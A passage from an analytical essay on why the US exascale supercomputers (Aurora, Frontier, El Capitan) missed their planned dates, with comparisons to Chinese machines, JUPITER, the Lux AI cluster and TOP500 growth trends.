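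Software was another obstacle. HPCwire wrote in 2012 that the hardware might be ready by 2018, since Intel, Cray and others said they intended to supply it, but that the software would take longer. This was too optimistic about the hardware. Software probably limited how soon scientists could use an exascale machine well, but it is a weaker explanation for the date of an HPL result, which requires running only one program.

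### The replacement cycle and the missing application

Another explanation, which Geist offered in 2016, was that the laboratories replaced their largest machines only every four or five years, so an exascale machine had to wait until one was due for replacement. His roadmap had 200-petaflop machines in 2017 and an exaflop machine in 2022, with nothing above 300 petaflops in between.

The purchases fit this account well. Summit, which filled Oak Ridge's 2018 slot, was in the 200-petaflop class that the laboratories' draft had scheduled for 2015, and the next slot there was Frontier's. A delay of two or three years in the technology could therefore become a delay of four years in the machine. But the cycle also depended partly on money, because of the leases on existing machines. Nor was it completely fixed, since in 2016 DOE moved the date for its first machine a year earlier.

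Geist also asked whether exascale lacked a "killer app", an application so urgent that the country could not wait for it. He reviewed the project's planned uses, including climate, combustion, cancer research and astrophysics, and found them important but not urgent, since none would save millions of lives by arriving a few years sooner.

Some earlier evidence supports this. In March 2010 Linda Petzold, a member of the advisory committee, asked what the next killer app for exascale was. Brown answered that the workshop he was reporting on had not been meant to find one. Robert Rosner, then director of Argonne, told the same meeting that researchers had made a real case for exascale in only a few areas. HPCwire wrote in 2012 that the scientific arguments had not excited the public enough to force politicians to act.

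Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample. Crawford told Congress that the weapons laboratories would need between half an exaflop and 1,000 exaflops over ten years, starting in about 2018. So an agency with a large budget had stated when it would need the computing power. But DOE's 2019 schedule put the weapons machine last, which suggests that the laboratories could manage without it for a while.

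The lack of an urgent application is better understood as a reason for the lack of funding than as a separate cause. A more urgent use might have persuaded the White House and Congress to pay earlier, or to accept a machine that used 60 or 100 megawatts, but it would not by itself have made chips more efficient. Foreign competition may have created some of the urgency instead. Feldman reported criticism that the 2023 schedule would let China and Japan take the lead, although Messina told The Next Platform that the department had moved the date to serve its own missions.

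Technology is the best-supported of these explanations, because outsiders can check how efficient each year's machines were. It is enough to explain why no 20-megawatt exascale machine appeared in 2018. But DOE was willing to run an exascale machine on up to 40 megawatts, and the best technology could have supported that around 2019. Money and the purchasing cycle are more likely reasons why DOE then waited until 2022.

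### Was 2018 only a stretch goal?

Some people in the field denied that exascale was late. In September 2012, insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* said that 2018 "was never a guaranteed delivery date". It described the date as a stretch goal, chosen because it seemed broadly achievable and meant to rally the industry and add urgency to the race. Its new estimate was 2022.

If this is right, the ratio of 1.4 measures a gap between ambition and result rather than a forecasting error. The best way to check is to look at what officials and planners said before the date slipped.

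Some of the evidence supports the defense. Stevens, White and colleagues wrote in *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale* that agencies were planning for "a possible Exascale Initiative". The laboratories' 2010 draft called its hardware figures "notional" and put the year 2018 in quotation marks at the head of the column. When the advisory committee discussed exascale that March, one member asked Andy White of Los Alamos, the other co-chair, whether anyone knew they could get there. White replied that exascale was a transformation in computer technology, but he did not say yes. Rosner said that what happened would depend on funding and feasibility.

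However, the same people used 2018 as a working date. The draft plan "targets exascale platform deliveries in 2018" and schedules other work to fit that date, including the choice of a programming model in 2013. Brown told the committee that organizational changes would be essential to meet "the 2018 target", and spoke of scientific discovery at exascale by 2018, which would require a machine to be in use by then. Neither the draft nor the minutes call 2018 a stretch goal, and Harrod, looking back in 2012, called it the timetable.

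So insideHPC was right that nobody had guaranteed 2018. DOE had no vendor contract and no budget for the machine. But planners treated the date as more than a slogan, and "stretch goal" appeared in print only once they were about to miss it. The date is most fairly described as a conditional plan, in which the machine would arrive in 2018 if the money came and the research worked. On that reading, 1.4 is still a fair measure of how the plan turned out, because a reader in 2009 also needed to estimate the chance that those conditions would fail.

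Stevens's testimony in May 2013 shows how much a forecast can depend on such conditions. His written statement said that everyone working in the field believed exascale would be a reality "by the end of this decade". Speaking to the committee the same day, he said that at current levels of research funding American vendors were unlikely to reach an affordable exascale machine until "considerably after 2020". The statements are compatible if only the first assumed a new national commitment. Someone who read only the written statement would have expected exascale at least a year or two too early.

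Dated documents like these are good evidence of how the stated date moved, but poor evidence of what anyone privately expected, especially when the writers were seeking funds. Horst Simon was on the committee that drafted the 2018 plan and later bet against an exaflop by November 2019. The draft doesn't show whether he already doubted the date when the committee chose it.

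## The Aurora supercomputer, from a 2018 contract to an exaflop in 2024

DOE's 2021 date for the first American exascale machine depended on Aurora, a supercomputer that Argonne had ordered in 2015 for delivery in 2018. Aurora reached an exaflop in May 2024, two years after Frontier. Aurora's history is documented well enough to show which problems delayed it and roughly how much time each one added.

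| Date | Event | Delivery expected at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Intel announces a contract for a 180-petaflop machine | 2018 |
| September 2017 | DOE presents Aurora as an exascale machine | 2021 |
| November 2017 | Intel drops the chip in the original design | 2021 |
| March 2019 | Intel and DOE announce a new contract for one exaflop | 2021 |
| July 2020 | Intel reports trouble with its 7 nm manufacturing | 2021, now in doubt |
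| October 2021 | Installation is under way | 2022 |
| June 2023 | Workers install the last blade | |
| November 2023 | About half the machine reaches 0.585 exaflops on HPL | |
| May 2024 | Aurora reaches 1.012 exaflops on HPL | |
| December 2024 | Argonne finishes acceptance testing | |
| January 2025 | Argonne opens Aurora to all users | |

### The first design and the cancelled chip

Intel announced the original contract on 9 April 2015. Aurora would have a peak speed of 180 petaflops and draw 13 megawatts. The contract also included Theta, a much smaller machine due in 2016. Intel would be the prime contractor, responsible to Argonne for the whole project, and Cray would build the machines. Intel had last been a prime contractor nearly two decades earlier, for ASCI Red, the first teraflop machine.

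The design relied on Knights Hill, a manycore processor that Intel had not finished. Intel's *Ushering in a New Era* (2015) described a machine of more than 50,000 nodes, each with its own processors and memory, and said Argonne could choose to expand it to 450 petaflops. Intel planned to make Knights Hill on its 10 nm process, a generation of chip manufacturing technology named by a nominal size. According to WikiChip, Intel first planned to deliver the chip in 2016, but problems with the 10 nm process delayed it to 2017.

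Outsiders saw little of this until the schedule was about to fail. In April 2017, deliveries for Aurora were still due to begin after those for Summit, which started that summer, according to the minutes of DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing (ASCAC, 2017). A month later Aurora was missing from the department's budget request. A DOE spokesman told insideHPC that the contract "is not cancelled" (*Is Aurora Morphing into an Exascale AI Supercomputer?*, 2017). In September Helland, the official in charge of DOE's computing research, showed the committee a new plan that moved Aurora from 2018 to 2021 and raised its speed from 180 petaflops to more than 1,000 (*Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, 2017). In November Intel announced in a blog post about its exascale strategy that it was dropping Knights Hill (Feldman, *Intel Dumps Knights Hill, Future of Xeon Phi Product Line Uncertain*,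 2017).

The late chip was only part of the reason for the new plan. Aurora's project director, Susan Coghlan, said in the talk *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer* (Coghlan, 2019) that Knights Hill was running late, and that DOE then told Argonne to give up the 2018 machine and aim for exascale in 2021. DOE wanted a machine by 2021 because its extra exascale money depended on delivering one by then, according to the September minutes of ASCAC (2017). If DOE had instead insisted on 180 petaflops from another chip, Argonne would probably have waited less than three years and received a far smaller machine.

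A design review of the new plan in September 2017 found "a credible path to success", but the House committee that funds DOE complained that the plan had changed greatly without a proper baseline for cost and performance. The committee asked for one within 90 days. Outsiders still knew little about the design. TOP500's *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be America’s First Exascale System* called it almost certain that Aurora would not combine ordinary processors with graphics chips (GPUs), but the final design did.

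### The 7 nm delay

In March 2019, Intel (2019) announced the rewritten contract, which called for one exaflop in 2021. Each node would contain two central processors, code-named Sapphire Rapids, and six GPUs, code-named Ponte Vecchio. Intel had never built a GPU for large data centers. In August 2019, Coghlan said the project was "on track" for 2021.

On 23 July 2020, Intel (2020) reported that the yield of its 7 nm process (the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work) was about a year behind target. *Intel 7nm Delayed By 6 Months* (Smith, 2020) reported that Intel now expected to ship Ponte Vecchio, which was to be the first 7 nm product, in late 2021 or early 2022. Aurora could not be complete in 2021 if its GPUs only started shipping at the end of that year.

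The date was already doubtful because of Aurora's other chip, the Sapphire Rapids processor. It used the older 10 nm process, and Intel promised it for the second half of 2021 in the same announcement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Intel Reports Second-Quarter 2020 Financial Results* (2020). Aurora needed more than 18,000 of these processors. Even if the GPUs had caused no delay, Intel would have had at most six months to make the processors, mount them and fill the racks.

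That autumn DOE's under secretary for science, Paul Dabbar, confirmed that Aurora was late and that Frontier would come first, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*. Dabbar had "a good degree of confidence" that Aurora would follow soon after. In November, analysts at Hyperion Research predicted that Aurora would be delivered in 2022 and come online in 2023. Jeff McVeigh of Intel called this too pessimistic in insideHPC's *At SC20 a Bridge to Ponte Vecchio* (2020). The last blade was not installed until June 2023 and ordinary users had to wait until 2025, so even Hyperion's forecast was too optimistic.

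Aurora's installation had begun by October 2021, when The Next Platform expected a working machine early the next year. But in January 2022 Intel was still sending customers only engineering samples of Sapphire Rapids. Intel planned to launch the processor in the second quarter (Smith, 2022, *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings*). It did not announce until May 2023 that it had delivered more than 10,000 of Aurora's blades.

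The GPUs also turned out slower than planned. In 2021 The Next Platform estimated a peak of 2.43 exaflops, based on about 54,000 GPUs at 45 teraflops each. Intel confirmed to The Next Platform in 2023 that the GPUs in the finished machine run at 31.5 teraflops each, though it rated the same chip at 52 teraflops when sold separately. The 2023 article attributed the difference to heat. Intel recovered about two-fifths of the lost peak performance by raising the number of GPUs to 63,744, in 10,624 nodes. At the speed per node of Aurora's record run, a machine of 9,000 nodes would have reached only 0.99 exaflops, even with every node working.

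### Eleven months from the last blade to an exaflop

After installation, Aurora took eleven months to reach an exaflop and another eight to open to everyone. Helland's schedule for Summit allowed seven months from the end of installation to acceptance and eleven to the start of regular research allocations. Aurora took eighteen months to reach the first of these stages and nineteen to reach the second. Summit had about 4,600 nodes, fewer than half as many as Aurora, and its processors came from suppliers with more experience of such machines.

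Most of Aurora's main parts were new at this scale. It had the largest installation yet of the Slingshot network, with almost 85,000 connections from the nodes alone (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025, *Aurora*). It was also the first large system to use Intel's oneAPI software, which programmers need to run anything on the GPUs.

One obstacle was hardware failure. Aurora's record run took some 40,000 node-hours (9,234 nodes for about 4.4 hours). If each node failed at random once every five years on average, and any failure ended the run, about 40 percent of attempts would succeed. If each node failed once a year, about one percent would. These failure rates are illustrative, but they show why engineers have to find and replace weak parts before they can get a good result, however well they have tuned the software.

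Brief network interruptions also cause trouble, even when nothing breaks. Aurora's record run used 55,404 processes in a 162-by-342 grid. At certain steps, all 162 processes in a column have to combine their results before any can continue. If one network link drops out briefly, the delayed process holds up the other 161, and the delay can spread through later steps. Goto and colleagues limited this spread by sending messages directly between pairs of processes at the most sensitive step, though this takes more messages. They also tested nodes and links before large runs to weed out slow ones.

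Goto and colleagues could not measure how much each of these changes helped, because they had the whole machine for only short periods and had to change several things at once. But their results show that the gains came almost entirely from using more nodes. In November 2023 Aurora reached 0.585 exaflops on 5,439 nodes, or 107.6 teraflops per node. In May 2024 it reached 1.012 exaflops on 9,234 nodes, or 109.6 teraflops per node. The number of nodes rose by 70 percent and the speed of each by only 2 percent, so the software was already nearly as good in November as in May. In November Aurora lacked enough nodes that could run together, though part of the machine may have been in use for other work.

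Allen and colleagues reported that Aurora's failure rates were similar to those of recent large AI training systems. Argonne now uses software that detects failing parts, tries to repair them automatically, and orders replacements if the repair fails. The laboratory also runs a random selection of tests before every job, because some faulty chips produce wrong results without reporting an error.

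Aurora's Rmax of 1.012 exaflops is 51.1 percent of its official Rpeak of 1.980 exaflops. In May 2023, The Next Platform expected 65 to 70 percent, which would have given 1.31 to 1.41 exaflops and first place on the November list. The shortfall can be divided into steps, starting from the theoretical speed of the GPUs alone.

| Step | Exaflops | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,744 GPUs at theoretical speed | 2.01 | |
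| Only the 9,234 nodes in the record run | 1.75 | 87% |
| Each node at its measured HPL speed when running alone | 1.28 | 74% |
| All of those nodes running together | 1.01 | 79% |

The largest loss occurs inside single nodes, before the network between them has any effect. The unused nodes account for a smaller loss, but Aurora could have reached about 1.16 exaflops if all of them had run at the same speed as the rest. Argonne has not tried this because it used the machine's time for science instead. As of September 2026, it had submitted no further full-system result.

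### Where the six years went

Aurora reached an exaflop in May 2024, almost six years late if counted from the middle of 2018. The table divides this delay by cause, treating the middle of each promised year as the due date and the middle of Intel's window for shipping Ponte Vecchio as the end of the 7 nm delay.

| Cause | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled chip and change to an exascale design | Mid-2018 to mid-2021 | 36 |
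| 7 nm trouble with Ponte Vecchio | Mid-2021 to spring 2022 | 9 |
| Late Sapphire Rapids, and further trouble with Ponte Vecchio | Spring 2022 to June 2023 | 15 |
| Bringing the installed machine to an exaflop | June 2023 to May 2024 | 11 |

The first entry is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because it combines Intel's failure to deliver Knights Hill with DOE's decision to ask for a much faster machine. The 10 nm process contributed by delaying Knights Hill. Sapphire Rapids was also a 10 nm product, but Intel was already making other 10 nm chips in large numbers by 2020, so Sapphire Rapids was probably late for other reasons.

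The 15 months in the third entry reflect delays in both the processors and the GPUs. Each blade needs both, so Intel could finish blades only as fast as the scarcer chip arrived. The Next Platform (2023) attributes the late installation to both delays but doesn't say which held it up longer.

The causes also overlapped, so removing any one of them would have saved less time than the table suggests. If the 7 nm process had worked on schedule, Intel would have had GPUs in 2021 but not the Sapphire Rapids processors Aurora needed. Ordinary testing also took up some of the last 11 months.

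### One company in every role

Intel designed Aurora's main chips, planned to make them in its own factories and held the contract for the whole machine. Deccan Herald's *China throws supercomputer challenge, the US slips* described Intel in 2020 as the last big American company that both designs and makes microprocessors. Intel's combination of roles made delays worse in several ways.

Intel traditionally designed each chip for one manufacturing process. When the 10 nm process was late, finished designs had to wait for it, because moving them to an older process meant redoing much of the work. Smith wrote in 2020 that Intel had only recently learned to move a design between processes. A chip designer without factories also needs a working process, but it can take its next design to another manufacturer. By July 2020 Intel was considering outside manufacturers for parts of Ponte Vecchio,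 which would have been much easier if it had designed the chip for outside manufacturing from the start.

Because Intel was the prime contractor, no independent company assembling the machine could propose another supplier's chips if Intel's were late. Cray's cabinets and network could work with other chips, and Frontier used them with AMD processors and GPUs, but Cray was Intel's subcontractor on Aurora. To switch, Intel would have had to bring in a rival's product to rescue its own contract, or Argonne would have had to cancel and start the purchase over. The 2018 redesign could have been an opportunity to change suppliers, but DOE kept Intel.

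Each additional new part also lowers the chance that a machine is on time. If the processor and the GPU each have an even chance of arriving on schedule, and their problems are unrelated, both are on time only one time in four. Problems inside one company are probably related, since both parts may depend on the same engineers and factories.

The arrangement had some merit. Intel was large enough to absorb a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars, while a smaller contractor might have gone bankrupt or walked away. Argonne also had a reason to accept the risk. DOE's laboratories deliberately buy different designs so that the country does not depend on one supplier, which means that one of them has to buy the less proven design.

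### A late machine eleven times as fast

The machine Argonne received has eleven times the peak speed of the one it ordered in 2015. Calling Aurora "six years late" is questionable because nobody in 2015 had promised an exaflop for 2018.

The two contracts give different overrun ratios, counting again to the middle of the promised year.

| Announcement | Time promised | Time to last blade | Ratio | Time to exaflop | Ratio |
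|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 39 months | 98 months | 2.5 | 109 months | 2.8 |
| March 2019 | 27 months | 51 months | 1.9 | 62 months | 2.3 |

The ratios for 2015 measure how long Argonne waited for a large new machine after first announcing one, so they are the right figures for a scientist who was planning research around a 2018 delivery. They are a misleading measure of how long engineers took to carry out a plan, because Intel abandoned the original plan after about two and a half years and started another.

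The 2019 ratios compare a promised exaflop with a delivered one, so they are a better guide to forecasts with a fixed specification. Both contracts were for delivery, so the installation of the last blade is the fairer endpoint and 1.9 is the fairer ratio. If Intel meant the end of 2021, the ratio falls to 1.5. DOE's September 2019 forecast has a higher ratio, 2.6, only because less of the promised time remained by then.

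Aurora's greater speed made up for some of the wait. If the original machine had run at its peak of 180 petaflops from January 2019 until Aurora opened in January 2025, Aurora could have matched its total arithmetic in six and a half months, by August 2025. This comparison ignores that a machine installed in 2018 would have been due for a successor in about 2023, probably an exascale machine. In effect, Argonne skipped a generation and received the next one about a year late. Under its 2014 plan, DOE expected to accept its first exascale machine in 2024, the year Argonne accepted Aurora.

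Researchers could not easily make up the time they lost to Aurora's delays. Of the 21 application teams in the Exascale Computing Project, 15 had worked closely with Argonne to prepare. But the project ended in 2023, and the teams first got access to Aurora late that year. Allen and colleagues list performance results for only three of them. Argonne had also promised its early users three months of dedicated time after acceptance, but they started their main research runs in January 2025, at the same time as everyone else.

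Aurora achieved most of what the second contract was meant to deliver. Of 11 reference applications that Allen and colleagues tested, nine met the goal of running 50 times as fast as on Titan or Sequoia. Nekbone, a fluid dynamics test that depends on memory speed, ran only 22 times as fast, and the image-recognition program ResNet-50 ran 42 times as fast.

### Who paid for the delay

The 2015 contract was worth more than $200 million for Aurora and Theta together, and the 2019 contract more than $500 million. The price per petaflop of peak speed fell from about $1.1 million to $250,000. But the larger machine draws 38.7 megawatts instead of the planned 13, which adds about $25 million a year to the electricity bill at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

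Intel also announced a $300 million write-off in 2021 at Intel Federal, the subsidiary that held the contract. The Next Platform guessed that Argonne might therefore have paid only $200 million in the end. Smith inferred in 2022 that Intel owed the government penalties for lateness. In its statement about its results, Intel mentioned only a "one-time Intel Federal charge".

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, described the charge differently in October 2021. He told The Next Platform that changes to the schedule and specifications would lead to the write-off, that accounting rules determined part of it, and that Intel would probably reverse some of it as yields improved. Producing more working chips would reduce an expected loss on making them, but not a refund to the government. Gelsinger's account is therefore consistent with Intel spending more to build the machine than the contract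 paid, in which case Argonne may have paid the full price. Both explanations could be partly true, and nobody outside the deal can tell how much of the $300 million each accounts for.

The delay also meant more spending and work for Argonne. In 2021 it bought Polaris, a smaller machine with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, partly so that researchers could prepare their software while they waited. Its staff spent six years helping 19 early research projects adapt their programs to run on test hardware and unfinished software. Some of that work would have been necessary for any new design, but delays prolong it.

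### What Aurora can establish

Aurora shows that a project with a signed contract can still miss its date. DOE had money, a named supplier and a favourable design review, and the project director said the machine was on track less than a year before Intel reported the 7 nm problem. Aurora does not show that such projects usually take twice as long as planned, since people study it because it went badly.

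The 2015 contract also covered Theta, which had the same supplier, builder and laboratory as Aurora. According to Coghlan, Argonne received and accepted Theta in 2016, "well ahead of schedule". Theta used Knights Landing, the chip generation before Knights Hill, and Intel had promised it for the following year rather than three years ahead. This suggests that Aurora's trouble came more from relying on a chip that was still years from completion than from Intel's role as prime contractor. But Theta also had only 3,624 nodes, against more than 50,000 in Aurora's first design, so its small size may have helped as much as its more mature chip.

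## Frontier, El Capitan and exascale machines outside the United States

Aurora must be compared with other machines to tell which of its troubles came from Intel and which come with any machine of that size. Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore are useful comparisons because they use the same cabinets and network as Aurora but AMD chips instead of Intel's.

### Frontier's schedule

On 7 May 2019 DOE announced a contract worth more than $600 million to build Frontier with Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought later that year. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2019) said Frontier would be delivered in 2021 and debut that year as the world's fastest computer. Aurora was still supposed to come first, according to Route Fifty's *Energy orders up most powerful supercomputer* (2019).

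| Stage | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the last cabinet | July 2021 | 18 October 2021 |
| HPL result above an exaflop | 2021 | 27 May 2022 |
| Opening to all users | Mid-2022, later 1 January 2023 | April 2023 |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* gives the planned delivery month and the actual dates. A roadmap in The Next Platform's *First Look At Oak Ridge’s “Frontier” Exascaler, Contrasted To Argonne’s “Aurora”* put full access in May or June 2022, and HPCwire (2022) reported the January date.

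Frontier's hardware was three months late, but only 18 days late by the 2018 purchasing schedule, which allowed until the end of September 2021. The machine reached an exaflop 11 months after the middle of 2021, the promised year, or five months after its end. By September 2019, DOE was giving 2022 as the date for the Oak Ridge machine, and it met that date.

DOE had also promised more than 1.5 exaflops, probably meaning peak speed. *Update on Exascale Systems* (Whitt, 2022) listed the same figure beside 27 petaflops for Titan and 200 for Summit, which are both peaks. Frontier's theoretical peak (Rpeak) is now 2.06 exaflops. It has never reached 1.5 on the HPL benchmark, where its first score was 1.102 and its best so far is 1.353.

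### Two million missing parts

The three-month delay in delivery came mostly from shortages of ordinary parts rather than advanced chips. By the end of 2020, the pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and many suppliers were quoting HPE waiting times 6 to 12 months longer than before. Frontier needed about 60 million parts of 685 kinds. Whitt's slides list 167 kinds in short supply, affecting more than two million parts. Many were cheap items such as voltage regulators and oscillators. Oak Ridge secured most of the processors through early orders and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders first.

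HPE and AMD assigned 15 people only to look for parts. They cut the number of critical shortages from 167 at the end of April 2021 to two by 9 July. In mid-July HPE still had enough of one type of oscillator for only 63 of the 74 cabinets. Finding the other 8,000 or so took three more weeks.

Those oscillators mattered more than their price suggests. Sixty-three cabinets hold 8,064 nodes, which would have reached about 0.96 exaflops at the per-node speed of Frontier's first exascale run, just short of one exaflop.

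### From the last cabinet to an exaflop

Testing took another seven months. Some of the 60 million parts failed as soon as engineers switched them on, and a single failure could stop a run across the whole machine. In February 2022 Justin Whitt, who directed the computing centre, told the laboratory's director that the team would not reach an exaflop in time for the next TOP500 list.

By the deadline for submissions, 13 May, Frontier had reached 614 petaflops, enough for first place but well short of the exaflop goal. Engineers noticed that power use rose and then suddenly dropped every four minutes, but only when all the nodes ran together. Phil Roth, a performance analyst, found that messages from processors with high identification numbers took longer to handle because the receiving processor searched a list for each sender, one entry at a time from zero. A debugging option in a software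 library, on by default, caused the search. With the option off, the next run reached 940 petaflops on 26 May, and a run the following morning passed an exaflop.

The TOP500 published that result three days later, although the deadline had passed. If the team had needed another week, the official date of the first exaflop would probably have been November 2022. When a slip is measured by HPL dates, a few days' work can therefore change it by months.

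Frontier's record run used 9,248 of 9,408 nodes, or 98 percent, so at this stage its working hardware was sufficient, but software was slowing it down. Aurora's main problem had been a lack of nodes that could run together.

Hardware trouble continued after the record. DatacenterDynamics reported daily failures during testing, some of them in AMD's GPUs. In an interview quoted by TechPowerUp (2022), Whitt said that the GPUs did not account for most of the problems, which were largely early failures spread across many kinds of parts. Whitt had a reason to defend a supplier, but one would expect widespread failures with so many new parts.

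Frontier opened to all users about 18 months after its last cabinet arrived, and Aurora did so 19 months after its last blade was installed. Aurora's wait was therefore nearly normal for an exascale machine, although on its own it looks like another Intel failure.

### What AMD's chips and HPE's design contributed

Frontier and Aurora were both due in 2021, but Aurora reached an exaflop 24 months after Frontier. Aurora's last hardware arrived 20 months after Frontier's, and Aurora's longer testing period added the other four months. Most of the gap must therefore have come from the supply of hardware, which for Aurora meant Intel's chips.

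AMD designs chips but owns no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes AMD's advanced processors and was already producing 7 nm chips in volume when Intel reported trouble with its 7 nm process. In 2020 DatacenterDynamics saw no concerns about AMD's plans for Frontier's chips. Frontier's central processor was a modified version of Milan, an existing AMD design, so the GPU was its only largely new main chip, whereas Aurora had to wait for two new chips.

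HPE's shared design is a weaker explanation. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* describes how HPE's Slingshot network and Shasta system design went into all three DOE machines. This probably saved work, since engineers could apply what they learned on one machine to another. But Aurora had the same cabinets and network as Frontier, so the shared design cannot explain why Frontier came first.

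Federal research money is also a weak explanation for the difference, because both AMD and Intel received it. DOE began paying AMD for exascale processor research in 2012, and later rounds supported the designs used in Frontier and El Capitan. Intel also received money in the earlier rounds and was one of six companies in the last round, PathForward, which combined more than $260 million from the government with over $170 million from the companies. The funding may have brought all the machines forward.

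### El Capitan and the three-way comparison

Under DOE's 2019 schedule, El Capitan, the weapons laboratories' machine, was due to arrive in 2023. In mid-2024 the Exascale Computing Project still expected it "later this year", at more than 2 exaflops, and its HPL result came that November. By late 2025 it had an HPL score of 1.809 exaflops and a peak of 2.82, so the answer to whether it met the speed target again depends on whether DOE meant HPL or peak speed.

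El Capitan's main chip, the MI300A, was a new kind of product that combined a CPU and a GPU in one package. This may have delayed the machine, but so may several other factors, and it is harder to separate the causes of El Capitan's delay than those of Frontier's or Aurora's.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Livermore |
| Prime contractor | HPE | Intel | HPE |
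| Cabinets and network | HPE | HPE | HPE |
| Main chips | AMD | Intel | AMD |
| Date promised in 2019 | 2021 | 2021 | 2023 |
| HPL result above an exaflop | May 2022 | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| Slip from middle of promised year | 11 months | 35 months | 17 months |
| Slip from end of promised year | 5 months | 29 months | 11 months |
| Overrun ratio, from middle of year | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

DOE bought Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, and HPE built the cabinets for all three, so the chip supplier is the obvious candidate to explain Aurora's extra delay. The documents on Intel's late chips support this explanation. The comparison alone is weak evidence, because even if suppliers made no difference and the order of the delays was random, Intel's machine would have had the longest delay one time in three.

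Aurora differed from Frontier and El Capitan in more than its chip supplier. Intel was also Aurora's prime contractor, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Intel's chips from the effect of Intel running the project. Argonne was also rewriting an old contract, while the other two laboratories were starting new ones. Frontier and El Capitan are not fully independent cases either, because both used AMD chips and were built by HPE, which could apply what it learned on Frontier to El Capitan.

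The evidence for a delay common to all three machines is stronger than the evidence for a difference between them. Even the two machines whose suppliers never had to abandon a chip were 5 to 17 months late, depending on the machine and how one interprets the promised year. El Capitan was late even though HPE had experience from Frontier. A reasonable guess from these cases is that a first-of-its-kind machine with a signed contract will be about a year late if nothing goes badly wrong with its chips, and two or three years late if something does.

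### The unlisted Chinese machines

Frontier may not have been the first exascale machine. According to reports in 2021, two Chinese supercomputers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had already passed an exaflop. Neither has an exascale result on the TOP500.

The evidence that China has unlisted exascale systems is thin. In its article on Frontier's failures, DatacenterDynamics wrote that China was "thought to be" running a number of them. By November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* described China as "known to have several" exascale-class systems. Neither article gives a speed, a date or a source, so the firmer wording does not reflect any new evidence. "Exascale-class" could also refer to theoretical peak speed, which on a machine like Aurora is about twice the HPL speed.

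The two Chinese machines' absence from the TOP500 is not good evidence against them. According to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, China's national laboratories boycott the list, and centres that stay off it may still run its benchmark, HPL, when testing a new machine. The machines probably exist, but outsiders cannot check that either one sustained an exaflop on HPL in 2021.

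China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 aimed for an exascale machine by 2020. If the reports are right, China missed that date by a year at most, which is no worse than Frontier's delay. If only published HPL results count, it was about five and a half years late.

### LineShine and JUPITER

China's first published exaflop result came in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place at 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its peak, using 42.2 megawatts. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built it around a custom Chinese processor. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November. LineShine makes it more believable that China could have built an exascale machine five years earlier, but it does not show when one ran.

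Outsiders also cannot calculate a delay for LineShine, because it entered the list as a finished machine, without the years of published target dates that came before Frontier and Aurora. The American programme looks so late partly because DOE published its dates years before the machines existed.

JUPITER Booster in Jülich, Germany, is easier to compare with a plan. When EuroHPC, the European partnership that funds it, chose the site in June 2022, installation was due to start in 2023. In November 2025, TOP500 (2025) reported that the machine was fully installed and had reached 1.000 exaflops, the first listed result at that level outside the United States. The gap of two years or more overstates the delay, because the plan gave a date for starting installation, not for reaching an exaflop. Frontier took eight months from its first cabinet to an exaflop. On a similar timetable, JUPITER would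 have been due in 2024, which makes it roughly a year late.

JUPITER used Nvidia's GH200, a commercial chip that many other customers also bought. Aurora depended on an unfinished chip, and Frontier was assembled during a pandemic parts shortage. JUPITER had neither problem, but it still seems to have been delayed by about as much as the AMD machines.

### Lux and DOE's purchases of commercial AI hardware

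The Department of Energy (DOE) has since tried to acquire supercomputers faster by sharing the investment with companies. In October 2025, DOE promised in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) that this approach would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". The first example was Lux, an AI cluster at Oak Ridge with AMD's MI355X GPUs, which DOE said would be deployed in early 2026.

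Lux was late too. Around July 2026, StorageReview described it as still under construction, and AMD expected the first funded research projects to start in October. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility announced that Lux entered the TOP500 on 16 November in 14th place, at 220.79 petaflops. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as live.

If "early 2026" meant by the end of March, the HPL result came seven and a half months late, with an overrun ratio of 2.5. That ratio is worse than Frontier's, although the delay was shorter. A promise made only five months ahead leaves little time to absorb ordinary problems. The comparison is somewhat harsh because DOE had promised deployment rather than a benchmark result. But the machine was still under construction in July, so it had missed its deployment date too.

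Even so, the new method took Lux from announcement to HPL result in under 13 months, compared with almost 37 months for Frontier. Much of the difference comes from buying a finished chip and from Lux's smaller size, at just over 4,000 GPUs to Frontier's 37,632. Lux's advertised speed makes it look much larger. Oak Ridge rates it at 40 exaflops for running AI models with 4-bit numbers, which is about 180 times its HPL score.

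DOE is still using the older method for Discovery, Frontier's successor, which is due in 2028 and will use AMD processors and GPUs that were still in development when DOE announced the machine. HPE will build Discovery, as well as two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, that run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). The three machines will again have the same buyer and builder but not the same chip supplier, and this time Intel is not one of the suppliers.

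## The slowdown in TOP500 performance growth after 2008 and 2013

Almost every machine described so far arrived late. TOP500 data can show whether supercomputing progress paused for a few years or slowed permanently. The list's editors track three measures: the speed of the fastest machine, the speed of the 500th, and the combined speed of all 500. All three are now growing much more slowly than when the Department of Energy chose 2018 as its exascale target.

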